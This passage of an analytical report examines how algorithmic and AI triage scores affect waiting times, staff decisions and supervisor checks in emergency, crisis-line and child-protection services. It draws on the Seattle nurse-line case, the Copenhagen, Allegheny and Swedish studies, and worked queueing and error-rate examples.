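Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, have applied this kind of mathematics to radiology, where triage software scans images for one disease and moves suspicious ones to the front of the radiologist's reading list. In *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms*, Thompson, Levine and colleagues (2023) modelled a clinic where one radiologist spends 10 minutes on each image and 10% of patients have the disease. The software had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 88% to 89%.

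The software saved diseased patients only a few minutes in a quiet clinic, but roughly 36 minutes on average at a load of 0.8. The paper also gives the saving at that load as "about an hour", which can't be right for this set-up because patients would wait only 40 minutes without the software. To show why such savings could matter, the researchers cite evidence that treating a stroke 15 minutes sooner leaves 3.9% of patients less disabled.

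Their measure averages the patients whom the software catches with those it misses. By the same formulas, the 5% of diseased patients whose scans the software misses would wait about 50 minutes, 10 minutes longer than without it. The researchers conclude that such software is most effective in a busy, short-staffed clinic. The average supports that, but those conditions also add the most delay for the patients it misses.

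Thompson and colleagues assume that the radiologist stops reading a routine image as soon as a flagged one arrives. A counsellor usually can't leave someone mid-conversation, so Cobham's version, in which the current contact finishes first, fits crisis lines better. In the invented service, allowing interruptions would cut the wait for flagged contacts from 5.6 minutes to just under one minute.

*A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to several diseases and to queues without interruptions. Its general equations for such queues reproduce the 5.6 and 27.8 minutes above. It also covers the effect on patients with urgent conditions that the software does not look for, which the earlier paper left out.

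In their simplest experiment, the software flags scans that suggest a blocked large artery in the brain. Other patients in the same queue have a subdural haemorrhage, which is bleeding between the brain and the skull, and no software checks for it. Saving time for the first group makes the second group wait longer. At a load of 0.8 and with 30 minutes per image, the saving for patients with a blocked artery peaks when the software wrongly flags about 20% of the scans without one. At that point, patients with bleeding wait less than 15 minutes longer on average. As false alarms increase further, the saving shrinks and the delay grows to about 50 minutes.

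The researchers point out that patients with a blocked artery always save more time, on average, than patients with bleeding lose. In their scenario, though, patients with bleeding outnumber the others by nearly four to one, so a per-patient comparison understates the total delay. Something similar could happen on a crisis line whose model is trained to detect suicide risk. A texter in danger from a violent partner might need help just as urgently but get no flag, and every flagged texter could then move ahead of them.

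Both papers calculate and simulate the effects of a set of error rates rather than measuring what happened to patients in a particular clinic. A Swedish trial has tested risk scores with real ambulance dispatchers. Another important difference between radiology and an emergency line is that callers can hang up or ring again while they wait.

### When people call again

People who give up make the queue shorter for everyone else. That can improve a service's figures, especially if it calculates the average wait only from the contacts it answered. If triage misses a person's risk and they hang up after 20 minutes, that average leaves out their wait, even though theirs is the worst triage failure.

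People who call again, by contrast, lengthen the wait, because each repeat call takes staff time even if the answer is only that help is on its way. If 8 people an hour contact the single counsellor and repeats add another 1.5 contacts of the usual length and mix, the total rises to 9.5 an hour and the average wait for unflagged contacts goes from 27.8 minutes to 136. The longer wait then gives more people a reason to call again. One repeat for every four original contacts would bring the total to 10 an hour, which is all the counsellor can handle, and the line would keep growing.

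A severity score can start this loop by giving the longest waits to people who know their need is urgent. A repeat call may also reveal that the person has got worse, or bring up something the first call-taker did not ask about. If staff treat the call only as an enquiry about the delay, they spend time on it but learn nothing that could correct the label.

The failure of the London Ambulance Service's new dispatch system in October 1992 is a well-known example of the loop, although the original errors were in ambulance records rather than severity scores. The software often had wrong or incomplete information about where ambulances were and which were free, so it made poor choices about which to send and sometimes sent more than one to the same incident. Warning messages piled up faster than staff could deal with them. As delays grew, people who were still waiting called again, and staff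 did not always recognize these calls as duplicates. The official inquiry, which reported in 1993, attributed much of the increase in calls to duplicates and callbacks. The service returned to a partly manual method after little more than a day.

### Seattle's nurse line

An unflagged person in the invented service waits longer but stays in the same line, while a low rating in Seattle can move a 911 caller into a different system, where no time limit applies to the ambulance.

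The Seattle Fire Department answers the city's medical 911 calls. It sends its own crews to the most serious cases and uses a contractor, American Medical Response (AMR), for most other ambulance trips. In February 2022 it began transferring callers whose problems seemed minor to a nurse line in Texas, which AMR's parent company runs. The nurses can give advice, arrange a video consultation, book a car to a clinic or order an AMR ambulance. They can also return a caller to the Fire Department if the case looks urgent, but AMR says this is rare.

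The idea had a reasonable basis. The city received 44% more low-level medical calls in 2021 than in 2017, and AMR was short of ambulance staff. In *10-hour ambulance delay puts Seattle's 911 call triage under scrutiny*, Daniel Beekman of The Seattle Times reported that the city charged AMR almost $1.4 million in penalties for late ambulances in 2021. Many experts told him that nurse lines can bring benefits when services run them well.

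But the city also changed AMR's contract. Previously, AMR had to reach at least 90% of the more urgent callers within 11½ minutes and 90% of the less urgent ones within an hour. A 2022 amendment exempted ambulances ordered by the nurse line from both limits. It also left them out of AMR's monthly reports, so the city stopped tracking how long those patients wait. In 2025 the nurse line received about 8,000 transfers, and more than 4,600 ambulance trips were exempt. A new five-year contract, signed that September, kept the exemption.

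### Pamela Hogan's wait

Pamela Hogan, 71, called 911 from her Seattle apartment at 4:18 p.m. on 8 April 2022. She had rheumatoid arthritis and severe knee pain, and she could not get up. A Fire Department dispatcher transferred her to the nurse line. She told the nurse she had been stuck in bed all day and her pain was 10 out of 10. The nurse ordered an ambulance and recommended care within four hours, but did not ask about her medical history, which included a heart attack.

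An AMR dispatcher estimated that the ambulance would take three to four hours. Hogan was no longer on the line, and nobody told her until she called again. Beekman used recordings and court documents to reconstruct what followed:

| Time | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 4:26 p.m. | Hogan calls to explain that she can't walk to the door to unlock it. |
| 4:55 p.m. | She calls again and learns that the wait is three to four hours. The dispatcher suggests a lift or a cab, but she can't get into a car. |
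| 5:25 p.m. | She mentions congestive heart failure and asks whether it gives her a higher priority. The dispatcher replies, "We're not going to play that game", and tells her that repeated calls are not appropriate. |
| 8:28 p.m. | An AMR dispatcher tells her to expect another 60 to 90 minutes. |
| 2:29 a.m. | AMR leaves a voicemail to say that an ambulance is on its way. |

The ambulance crew left three minutes after reaching her building and recorded that they could not find the patient. Hogan had said they could break down her door if necessary. Her body lay in the apartment for six weeks before anyone found it.

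Her case illustrates most of the steps in the calculation. By the time AMR left the voicemail, its ambulances had gone to about three dozen Seattle patients who had called 911 after her but had not gone through the nurse line, so they had overtaken her in the queue. She called back four times, and each call took up a dispatcher's time and usually an AMR dispatcher's as well. At 5:25 she also gave new medical information that might have changed her priority, but waiting callers had no direct way to update the nurse line, and she never spoke to a nurse again. Experts told Beekman that staff should reassess patients each time they call.

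Whether the delay killed her is disputed, and there was no autopsy. The medical examiner's office gave probable heart disease as the cause and 9 April as the date of death, and found no receipts or food in the apartment from after her first call. But records show calls from her phone to a bank and a medical clinic on 10 April, which suggests she was alive about a day and a half after the voicemail.

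Her estate sued the city and AMR in 2025. Beekman's *AMR settles wrongful death lawsuit over Seattle woman's 10-hour ambulance wait* reports that the estate's experts argued that lying immobile for so long had probably worsened her heart problems and contributed to her death. The defendants' experts considered the response to her knee pain appropriate, so the claim that she was under-triaged is contested. A judge refused to dismiss the case because the facts were in dispute. In the summer of 2026, the estate dropped the city from the suit and immediately settled with AMR on confidential terms, so no jury decided the question.

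### The AI prompts came later

No AI model sent Hogan to the nurse line. The Fire Department began using AI prompts on live calls in December 2023, about 20 months after her death. The OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, links the software to delayed responses and at least one wrongful-death lawsuit. If that lawsuit is the Hogan case, the entry is wrong to link it to the software.

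The software, made by the Danish company Corti, listens to all medical 911 calls and displays a message when it rates one as suitable for the nurse line. The dispatcher decides whether to transfer the caller, and the department says it doesn't penalize anyone for ignoring a prompt. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) reported that callers had not been told and that there had been no public review.

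The department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the prompts with a 50% increase in transfers to the nurse line. A spokesperson later corrected the figure to 32%. If the prompts caused the whole increase and it lasted, they would account for about 1,900 of the 8,000 transfers in 2025. Sayre had also hoped the prompts would make dispatchers more consistent with one another, but he later said this hadn't happened.

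In 2024 the nurses still sent 59% of transferred callers to hospital by ambulance. For these people, a prompt only delays the ambulance. An under-triaged caller could therefore lose hours even though the nurse recognizes that they need one. Nobody knows how often this happens, because the city doesn't track the waits and the department had no figures on outcomes to share in May 2026. Other callers may well benefit, since each diversion can free an ambulance for someone more seriously ill.

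The Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (August 2026) does not fill this gap because it covers a different product, Corti Assistant. This pilot tool transcribes conversations between ambulance crews and patients to help crews with their records. It plays no part in deciding which 911 callers go to the nurse line.

In September 2026 the city council's public safety committee questioned fire officials about the nurse line and the prompts. Beekman reported in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* that the waits were still untracked. Fire Chief Harold Scoggins told the committee that these calls were "now out of our system" because they had been rated lower-level emergencies. Committee chair Bob Kettle wants the city to track the waits and consider time limits, but AMR would have to agree to any change before its contract ends.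 Officials also said, without giving details, that the University of Washington was evaluating the AI program.

In November, another warning came to light. A city technology officer had told the department in 2019 that AI on medical calls could worsen bias, according to the Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026). She recommended several precautions, including a plan to share details with the public, but the department apparently did little about them. FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports that her memo mentioned accents, disabilities and race, and that experts now want the department to suspend the prompts until it completes a public evaluation. If the software misjudged callers with certain accents more often, they would also face more of the long, untracked waits.

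The university's evaluation could show whether that happens, but it had produced no results or timetable by early November, according to NewsBreak's *Experts urge review of AI*, a summary written partly by AI. The mayor's office has promised a public update in early 2027 on the city's uses of AI.

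## How front-line staff act on a wrong score

A call-taker, nurse or counsellor usually receives the label along with the caller. Their conversation is often the first chance for a person to notice that the score is wrong, because what the caller says may contradict it. Staff can miss the error if they trust the software too much, but they can also ignore correct scores if they trust it too little.

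### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias means following a machine's output, or its silence, when other available information contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation and later in clinical software, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* It leads to two kinds of error:

- An error of commission is acting on a wrong output. A call-taker sees the label "armed person" and asks for police, although the caller has just explained that the object is a toy.
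- An error of omission is failing to act because the software gave no warning. A counsellor sees no flag and doesn't ask about a plan, although the texter has written about saying goodbye to people.

In the invented service with 1,000 contacts, staff could make an error of commission on any of the model's 90 false alarms and an error of omission on any of its 20 missed cases. Omissions are probably harder to catch, because nothing on the screen prompts anyone to look again.

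Staff also make mistakes without software, so agreement with a wrong score doesn't prove that the score caused the error. A fair test compares how often people make a particular mistake with and without seeing the wrong advice. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) made this comparison in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, in which 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. In some consultations, an AI assistant displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. In the others, it ran in the background, hidden from the doctors.

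When the assistant's leading diagnosis was wrong, doctors who could see it put the same wrong diagnosis first 55.8% of the time. Doctors who could not see it did so 38.8% of the time. Most of the agreement would therefore probably have happened anyway, and the visible advice accounts for at most the remaining 17 percentage points. Even that difference could be chance, because the odds ratio was 2.08 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.89 to 5.19. (An odds ratio of 1 would mean no effect.)

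Doctors also did better with the assistant, including the correct diagnosis among their three suggestions in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% without it. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the assistant, and the doctors could not use their usual reference works, which may have made the assistant look more useful. Even if the gain is real, it is an average, and as with waiting times, an average improvement can hide worse results for patients whose conditions the software gets wrong.

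### Experiments with planted errors

The errors in that study arose naturally, but other researchers have planted wrong advice, which lets them control when errors occur. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

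| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. Part of the gap between the columns exists because correct suggestions improved the ratings in the first column. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't separate that benefit from the harm done by wrong suggestions. The researchers also set the suggestions' error rate at 30%. A product that was wrong less often would cause fewer such mistakes, but its users might trust it more when it was wrong.

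Other experiments found similar results, with smaller effects where a figure is available. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* cites a randomized study at several centres in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3% when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them far more likely to decide correctly, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they had been with no advice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* reports the same tendency in a randomized trial of physicians who used a language model.

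These experiments show that wrong advice can mislead trained people who have the evidence in front of them, but they are a poor guide to how often this would happen on an emergency line. The participants were clinicians working through test cases, not call-takers or crisis counsellors, and no patient would be harmed if a participant followed the software's wrong advice.

### Ignoring alerts that are usually false

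People also learn to ignore software that often raises false alarms, a habit known as alert fatigue. Algorithm aversion is a broader reluctance to use an algorithm's recommendations after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is more accurate than the person.

When emergencies are rare, most flags can be false alarms, which encourages this habit. When only 10 of the 1,000 contacts in the invented service were urgent, the model flagged 107 people, of whom 99 did not need priority. A counsellor who dismissed every flag without reading it would be right about 93% of the time, but would also dismiss all eight urgent cases the model had caught and might never learn what happened to those people.

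Alert fatigue can cancel the benefit of a more sensitive model. If lowering the alert threshold causes so many false alarms that staff stop reading the flags, the service may respond to fewer emergencies than it did before the change.

### Why the Copenhagen alert made little difference

The cardiac-arrest alert that was right only 17.8% of the time comes from a trial at Copenhagen's emergency medical service. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested whether the alert helped dispatchers, most of them nurses, recognize an arrest during the call. A dispatcher who recognizes an arrest can tell the caller how to start chest compressions before the ambulance arrives.

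The model analyzed calls from September 2018 to December 2019 and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a threshold, a computer randomly showed or suppressed the alert. Dispatchers were free to ignore an alert, but those who accepted it were supposed to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician immediately.

The main analysis covered 654 confirmed arrests that the model had detected. Dispatchers recognized 296 of 318 (93.1%) when the alert appeared and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when it did not, but the difference was not statistically significant. They took about 1.7 minutes to recognize an arrest in both groups, although the alert came about 20 seconds sooner.

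Across the 169,049 calls it processed, the model detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers. Several factors help explain why this advantage did not improve results in practice.

The model and the dispatchers mostly recognized the same cardiac arrests. An alert could improve recognition only when the model caught an arrest that the dispatcher would have missed. In the group without alerts, the model caught 32 of 336 arrests (9.5%) that dispatchers missed. Even if dispatchers had accepted every alert, recognition could have risen by only 9.5 percentage points, slightly less than the 10-point rise the trial was designed to detect.

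The trial was therefore too small to show whether the alert helped. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 7, so the alert might have been useless or might have helped dispatchers recognize most of the arrests they would otherwise have missed. Dispatchers still missed 22 arrests despite an alert on their main screen.

False alarms are a likely reason. More than four in five alerts were wrong, while dispatchers were right in 55.8% of the calls where they suspected a cardiac arrest. A dispatcher who had heard the whole call therefore had grounds to trust their own judgement. The software also did not explain its predictions, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out, so an alert gave dispatchers no new fact to check with the caller. Blomberg and colleagues regret not giving dispatchers more training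 and recommend making the alerts more specific.

The trial did not measure why dispatchers ignored alerts, so alert fatigue is only an inference. The service showed 2,581 alerts in 16 months, or about five a day for the whole centre, which is not an overwhelming number. If false alarms were the problem, they probably made dispatchers believe the alerts less rather than giving them too many to read.

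Blomberg and colleagues estimate that following every alert would have led dispatchers to recognize 54 more arrests and send 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 extra ambulances for each additional arrest recognized, which may be tolerable. The number is not higher because dispatchers had already sent a full response to nearly two-thirds of the calls with false alerts. Whether the extra responses are worthwhile depends on how many other patients would wait longer for an ambulance as a result.

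### The fault in Allegheny County

Dispatchers in Copenhagen did not always follow the software, though it was often right. In Allegheny County, child-protection staff often saw wrong scores because of a fault. Deliberately showing staff wrong scores in real cases would be unethical, so the fault gave researchers a rare chance to study how experienced staff respond to them.

Workers on Allegheny County's child-protection hotline decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which has two models. One predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home, and the other predicts whether someone will report the child again. Each prediction becomes a score from 1 to 20. A report may involve several children, but the worker sees only the highest score from either model for any of them. If a child's removal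 score is 18 or more, the screen also shows a flag for mandatory investigation. Workers can still decline to investigate a flagged report if a supervisor approves.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that workers had seen with scores recalculated later from the correct records. It covered 11,802 reports, excluding those that the law required the county to investigate, such as reports of sexual abuse. The original scores were wrong because some of the database queries that supplied the models returned zero by mistake. Some smaller mismatches arose because information about a case, such as who the suspected perpetrator was, changed over time.

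Many of the scores were right or nearly right. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) re-analysed 10,946 reports in a later paper also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. By their counts, 53% of the scores were too low, 24% were too high and 22% were exactly right. They report that only 10% were wrong by more than five points.

Workers relied on more than the displayed score when deciding which reports to investigate. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, but only around 30% of the others. The visits tended to support these choices. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the families they visited in this range whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

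Workers did take the tool into account. Before the county introduced it, they investigated 58% of the reports that would have qualified for a mandatory flag. Afterwards they investigated 71%, while the share of all reports they investigated stayed at about 45%. Their decisions moved closer to the models' predictions and matched the recalculated scores better than the wrong scores shown on the screen.

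### Missing flags and wrong flags

The fault also changed which reports had the mandatory flag. The counts from the 2022 re-analysis are:

| | Flag shown | Flag not shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recalculated score called for a flag | 891 | 1,958 |
| Recalculated score did not call for a flag | 41 | 8,056 |

More than two-thirds of the flags that should have appeared were missing, and very few appeared by mistake. The fault therefore provides much more evidence about errors of omission than errors of commission.

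Encouragingly, workers investigated about the same share of reports that deserved a flag whether or not the flag appeared. In the 2020 analysis, this held even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

The evidence on errors of commission, in which staff act on a wrong flag, is weak. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers investigated 57% of wrongly flagged reports, compared with 66% of all flagged reports and 45% of all reports. They took the lower rate for wrongly flagged reports as a sign that workers could resist a wrong flag, even though doing so required a supervisor's approval. But that rate was also well above the rate for all reports, as one would expect if wrong flags prompted some unnecessary investigations.

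Fogliato and colleagues lean towards this second reading. In their re-analysis, workers seemed more likely to investigate reports with a wrong flag than comparable reports without one, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services for the family. Neither result was statistically significant. With about 41 cases, the 57% figure has a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 15 percentage points. The data are compatible with workers either resisting wrong flags or following them.

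### What the Allegheny result can support

Workers could have produced the main pattern without noticing any wrong scores. Reports with underestimated scores were, on average, more serious than other reports with the same displayed score, so a worker who never saw the score and judged only the call and the records would also have investigated more of them. The study shows that workers did not rely on the score alone, but it does not show that they could tell when the score was wrong.

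The researchers looked back at decisions that workers had already made. They could partly predict how far off each score would be from other information about the cases, so the errors were not random. Cases whose scores were too low also led to services or were reopened more often than correctly scored cases with the same recalculated score. The two groups may have differed in ways that workers could see but neither score captured.

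The recalculated score is what the models would have predicted with the right inputs, and it can still be wrong about the danger to a child. The decision to provide services is a better check, but it is also the agency's judgement. It exists only for families that social workers visited, so the data on visits would not reveal an underestimated case that workers wrongly turned away.

Workers in Allegheny also had advantages that many emergency staff lack. They could open the original records and had time to read them, and the family's history was correct there even when the models received zeros. Many had done the job before the tool existed and knew how to assess a family without a score. A counsellor who knows only what the texter has written, or a call-taker who joined after the software arrived, might do worse.

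Workers corrected for many wrong scores but apparently did not recognize the fault that caused them. The screen showed the score but not its inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that displaying the inputs might have revealed the zeros, but they warn that workers might then have trusted the display and stopped checking the records.

### Later studies of child-protection scores

Later work on the same tool confirms that workers and the models disagreed, but not that the workers were more accurate. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022) compared workers' decisions with those the tool would have made alone. The tool alone was 4.5% more accurate than workers using it in one analysis and 2% less accurate in another. The researchers concluded that they could no longer say which was better.

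The finding about race was more stable. Both analyses indicated that the tool alone would have produced larger racial disparities than the workers did, and Fogliato and colleagues found the same pattern. Workers investigated 62% of reports involving Black children and 53% of other reports. If the county had investigated the same number of reports but chosen only those with the highest displayed scores, the figures would have been 66% and 51%, a gap of 15 percentage points instead of 9.

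*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomized trial of a similar tool in another county, gives better evidence about outcomes. It covered 4,681 cases in which teams of about five people, including a supervisor, discussed reports of maltreatment. For a random selection of families, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would end up in foster care. Teams consulted the score in at least 73% of the decisions for which it was available.

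Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of families overall. The reduction did not come from investigating more of the children with high scores. Notes from the discussions suggest that having the score made it easier for the teams to consider what had recently changed in a family. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams made better decisions than an automatic rule based on the score would have.

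That trial indicates that people can benefit from a score without always following it, though it did not test wrong scores. The conditions were favourable because most reports went to a team that met the next weekday morning, so several people could compare the score with the family's history. This is harder for a call-taker working alone with more calls coming in.

### Choosing between patients in Sweden

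The Swedish MADLAD trial tested scores under conditions closer to those of an emergency line. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) covers moments when an ambulance became free and at least two low-priority patients were waiting for it. The trial ran at dispatch centres in Uppsala and, from June 2024, Västmanland.

The dispatcher selected the waiting patients and pressed a button. In half of the situations, chosen at random, the screen then marked the patient with the highest risk score, and in the rest it showed no mark. The dispatcher discussed the choice with the nurses who had taken the calls, then sent the ambulance. A decision counted as correct if the ambulance went to the patient who turned out to have the worst vital signs, or tied for the worst, as measured by the National Early Warning Score.

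Across 1,245 situations, dispatchers chose correctly in 68.3% with the mark and 62.5% without it. Choosing at random would have been correct in 55.7%. The odds ratio was 1.28, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.00 to 1.63, so the benefit could range from none to substantial. The researchers had wanted 1,500 situations but stopped early because one of them needed the results for a doctoral thesis. They warn that whether the result is statistically significant could depend on the random numbers used to fill in missing vital signs.

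Dispatchers mostly followed the mark, choosing the patient with the highest risk score in 80.9% of situations when they could see the mark and 54.0% when they couldn't. The median time from pressing the button to sending the ambulance was 96 seconds with the mark, compared with 202 seconds without it. Faster decisions help when patients are waiting, but they may also mean that dispatchers and nurses discussed the choice less.

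When dispatchers rejected the tool's choice, they usually did not improve on it. They chose differently in 19.1% of situations, or about 126 of 660. Spangler and colleagues estimate that following the tool's choice every time would have raised the share of correct decisions from 68.3% to 72.2%, a gain of about 26 correct decisions.

Dispatchers corrected at most about a quarter of the tool's mistakes. The tool chose wrongly in 27.8% of situations. Even if every override changed whether the choice was right, the net loss of 3.9 points means that overrides corrected a wrong choice in only 7.6% of all situations and replaced a right choice with a wrong one in 11.5%.

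The other three-quarters were not necessarily obvious errors. Dispatchers had to choose before anyone had measured the patients' vital signs, and the call may have given no hint that the tool was wrong. Vital signs also leave out some reasons for sending an ambulance, such as severe pain. The researchers had not planned the estimate for full compliance in advance. Dispatchers were also supposed to exclude cases that distance or danger at the scene would decide, though in everyday use those would be good reasons to override a score.

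The screen also showed the tool's confidence in its choice, with red for high and orange for low. This could have helped dispatchers decide when to overrule the tool, because it was right in 78.5% of high-confidence situations and 67.4% of low-confidence ones. But they followed it almost equally often at both levels, in 81.7% of high-confidence situations and 80.3% of low-confidence ones.

Dispatchers' willingness to follow the tool did not change significantly over nearly four years. Some may have wanted its advice when they did not get it. The trial had more situations with the mark than without, and the researchers suspect that some dispatchers repeated the process after being assigned to the group without the mark.

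### When staff follow a score and when they ignore it

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the type of task influences whether people defer to a machine (automation bias) or reject its advice (algorithm aversion). Most research on automation bias involves diagnosing an existing fact, such as whether an engine has failed, while most research on algorithm aversion involves forecasts, such as whether a student will do well. Everyone makes mistakes in forecasting, so people may be less willing to accept a machine's forecast.

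The ambulance trials don't fit this pattern very well. Dispatchers in Copenhagen sometimes ignored correct cardiac arrest alerts, even though recognizing a cardiac arrest is a diagnosis. Dispatchers in Sweden usually followed the tool when deciding which of two unseen patients was sicker, although that task involves more prediction.

Whether staff have good evidence of their own may matter more. Copenhagen's dispatchers heard the same call as the model, and Allegheny's workers could read the family's records. The Swedish dispatchers had to compare patients whom different nurses might have assessed, with no direct measurement of how ill either was. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to check. This explanation fits all three services, but it was proposed after the results were known, and the services also differed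 in staff, software and type of decision.

Complex tasks and time pressure can also increase reliance on software, according to studies that De-Arteaga and colleagues review. Emergency work often involves both. For example, Wang and colleagues report that call-takers in Singapore have one minute to decide how urgent a case is. In that time, a call-taker might ask one more question but could hardly read a patient's history. Staff at a busy service could therefore become less able to correct wrong scores when long queues make under-triage most harmful.

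Staff may also respond differently to scores that are too low than to scores that are too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of judges in Maryland who received sentencing recommendations that other people had miscalculated. The judges tended to follow recommendations that were too lenient for violent offences, but discounted those that were too harsh. A service should therefore measure staff responses to each kind of error separately, because staff who handle one well may not handle the other well.

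People who expect to justify their decisions show less automation bias, and people who see an algorithm repeat a mistake rely on it less. The second effect depends on staff seeing the mistake. A false alarm often becomes obvious when the caller answers a question or the ambulance arrives, but a call-taker may never find out what happened to someone whose severity the software underrated. Staff could therefore learn on the job to distrust alerts while still trusting reassuring labels.

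## When a supervisor's authorisation stops an error and when it passes it on

A supervisor can catch a mistake that front-line staff have made or accepted. The mistakes they are likely to catch depend on which decisions the service requires a supervisor to approve, because that rule determines what happens when the supervisor is busy, unsure or away.

| Arrangement | If the supervisor does nothing | Error it favours |
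| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval needed to send help | Nobody goes | Under-triage |
| Approval needed to overrule the score | The score stands | Whichever error the score contains |
| Review of an alert that others have already received | Recipients act on the alert | Over-triage |

Crisis Text Line requires a supervisor's approval to send help, so both the counsellor and the supervisor must be convinced that it is needed. This can stop a false alarm, but it can also block help in a real emergency. A refusal need not be final, because Crisis Text Line has the counsellor keep texting throughout, and something the texter writes later can change the decision.

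Allegheny County required a supervisor's approval to turn away flagged reports, which made it harder to correct scores that were too high. Requiring approval to upgrade a "low acuity" caller would do the same for scores that were too low.

Reviewing an alert after it goes out suits threats where a minute's delay could be fatal, such as a gun in a school. But the reviewer has to reach everyone who received the alert before they act on it. At Kenwood High School, staff cancelled the false gun alert, but police still handcuffed a student.

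### What each extra check removes and loses

Requiring two approvals sounds much safer than requiring one. In the invented service, the model flags 80 urgent contacts correctly and 90 others by mistake. Suppose that a reviewer passes 90% of the correct flags and 10% of the false ones, and that any further reviewer does equally well and judges independently:

| Independent checks | False alarms left | Real emergencies left | Share of remaining flags that are right |
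| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90 | 80 | 47% |
| One | 9 | 72 | 89% |
| Two | 0.9 | 64.8 | 99% |
| Three | 0.1 | 58.3 | 99.8% |

The first check is well worth having, since it stops 81 false alarms but only 8 real emergencies. The second stops about 8 more false alarms and another 7 emergencies, so it is worthwhile only if an unneeded response does almost as much harm as a missed emergency. The third stops less than one false alarm and more than 6 emergencies. The model also never flagged 20 urgent cases, so a service with two checks would miss 35 of its 100 urgent cases unless staff found them some other way.

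The table also overstates how well the second check usually stops false alarms. The share of false flags that pass both checks is the share the reviewer approves multiplied by the share *of those* that the supervisor also approves. The second share is 10% only if the reviewer's approval doesn't make the supervisor more likely to approve a flag.

Suppose the supervisor reads only the reviewer's summary and passes 70% of the false flags that arrive. Of the 9 false flags that the reviewer let through, about 6 remain instead of about 1. A manager who multiplied the two error rates would expect the checks to stop 99% of false alarms, but they stop 93%, only slightly more than the reviewer stops alone.

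A supervisor who approves most requests will probably approve most of those for real emergencies too. If this one approved 97% of the correct flags, 70 real emergencies would remain instead of 65. Such a supervisor therefore rejects fewer real emergencies than one who checks carefully. The main danger is that the service relies on protection it doesn't have, and accepts a less accurate model or a more forceful response because "a supervisor always checks".

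### Separate reviewers can still make the same mistakes

Keeping the reviewer and the supervisor apart doesn't make their errors independent, because some false alarms are hard for anyone to recognize. A texter quoting dark song lyrics, for example, could mislead both of them.

Suppose that 80 of the 90 false flags are easy to recognize and 10 are hard. Each person passes 2.5% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones, which is still 10% overall:

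| | False flags | Passed by the reviewer | Also passed by the supervisor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to recognize | 80 | 2 | 0.05 |
| Hard to recognize | 10 | 7 | 4.9 |
| Total | 90 | 9 | about 5 |

About 5 false alarms get through, although the reviewer and the supervisor don't know each other's decisions. The reviewer has already removed most of the easy cases, so the supervisor sees mainly hard ones. In general, the share that passes both people equals the square of the average pass rate plus the variance of the pass rate between cases. Here the square is 1% and the variance adds 4.5%, so differences in difficulty matter more than the reviewers' average skill.

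A supervisor who has the same evidence as the reviewer can do little about hard cases. New evidence would help more, such as the answer to a question nobody has asked yet, or information from a call to someone who is with the person.

### Why supervisors tend to agree

The supervisor often sees the same score as the reviewer. In the experiment with planted errors, even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was wrong. A second radiologist who saw the same suggestion could easily make the same mistake. Low and colleagues' idea of using a model to alert supervisors earlier carries this risk. If a high score worries the counsellor and then the supervisor, their agreement may reflect the score rather than two independent assessments.

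A summary can have a similar effect. A call-taker who believes that a caller is armed will report the details that point to a weapon and may leave out the remark that it was a toy. The supervisor then judges a case that contains no sign of the mistake. Text services have an advantage because the supervisor can read the conversation itself if there is time.

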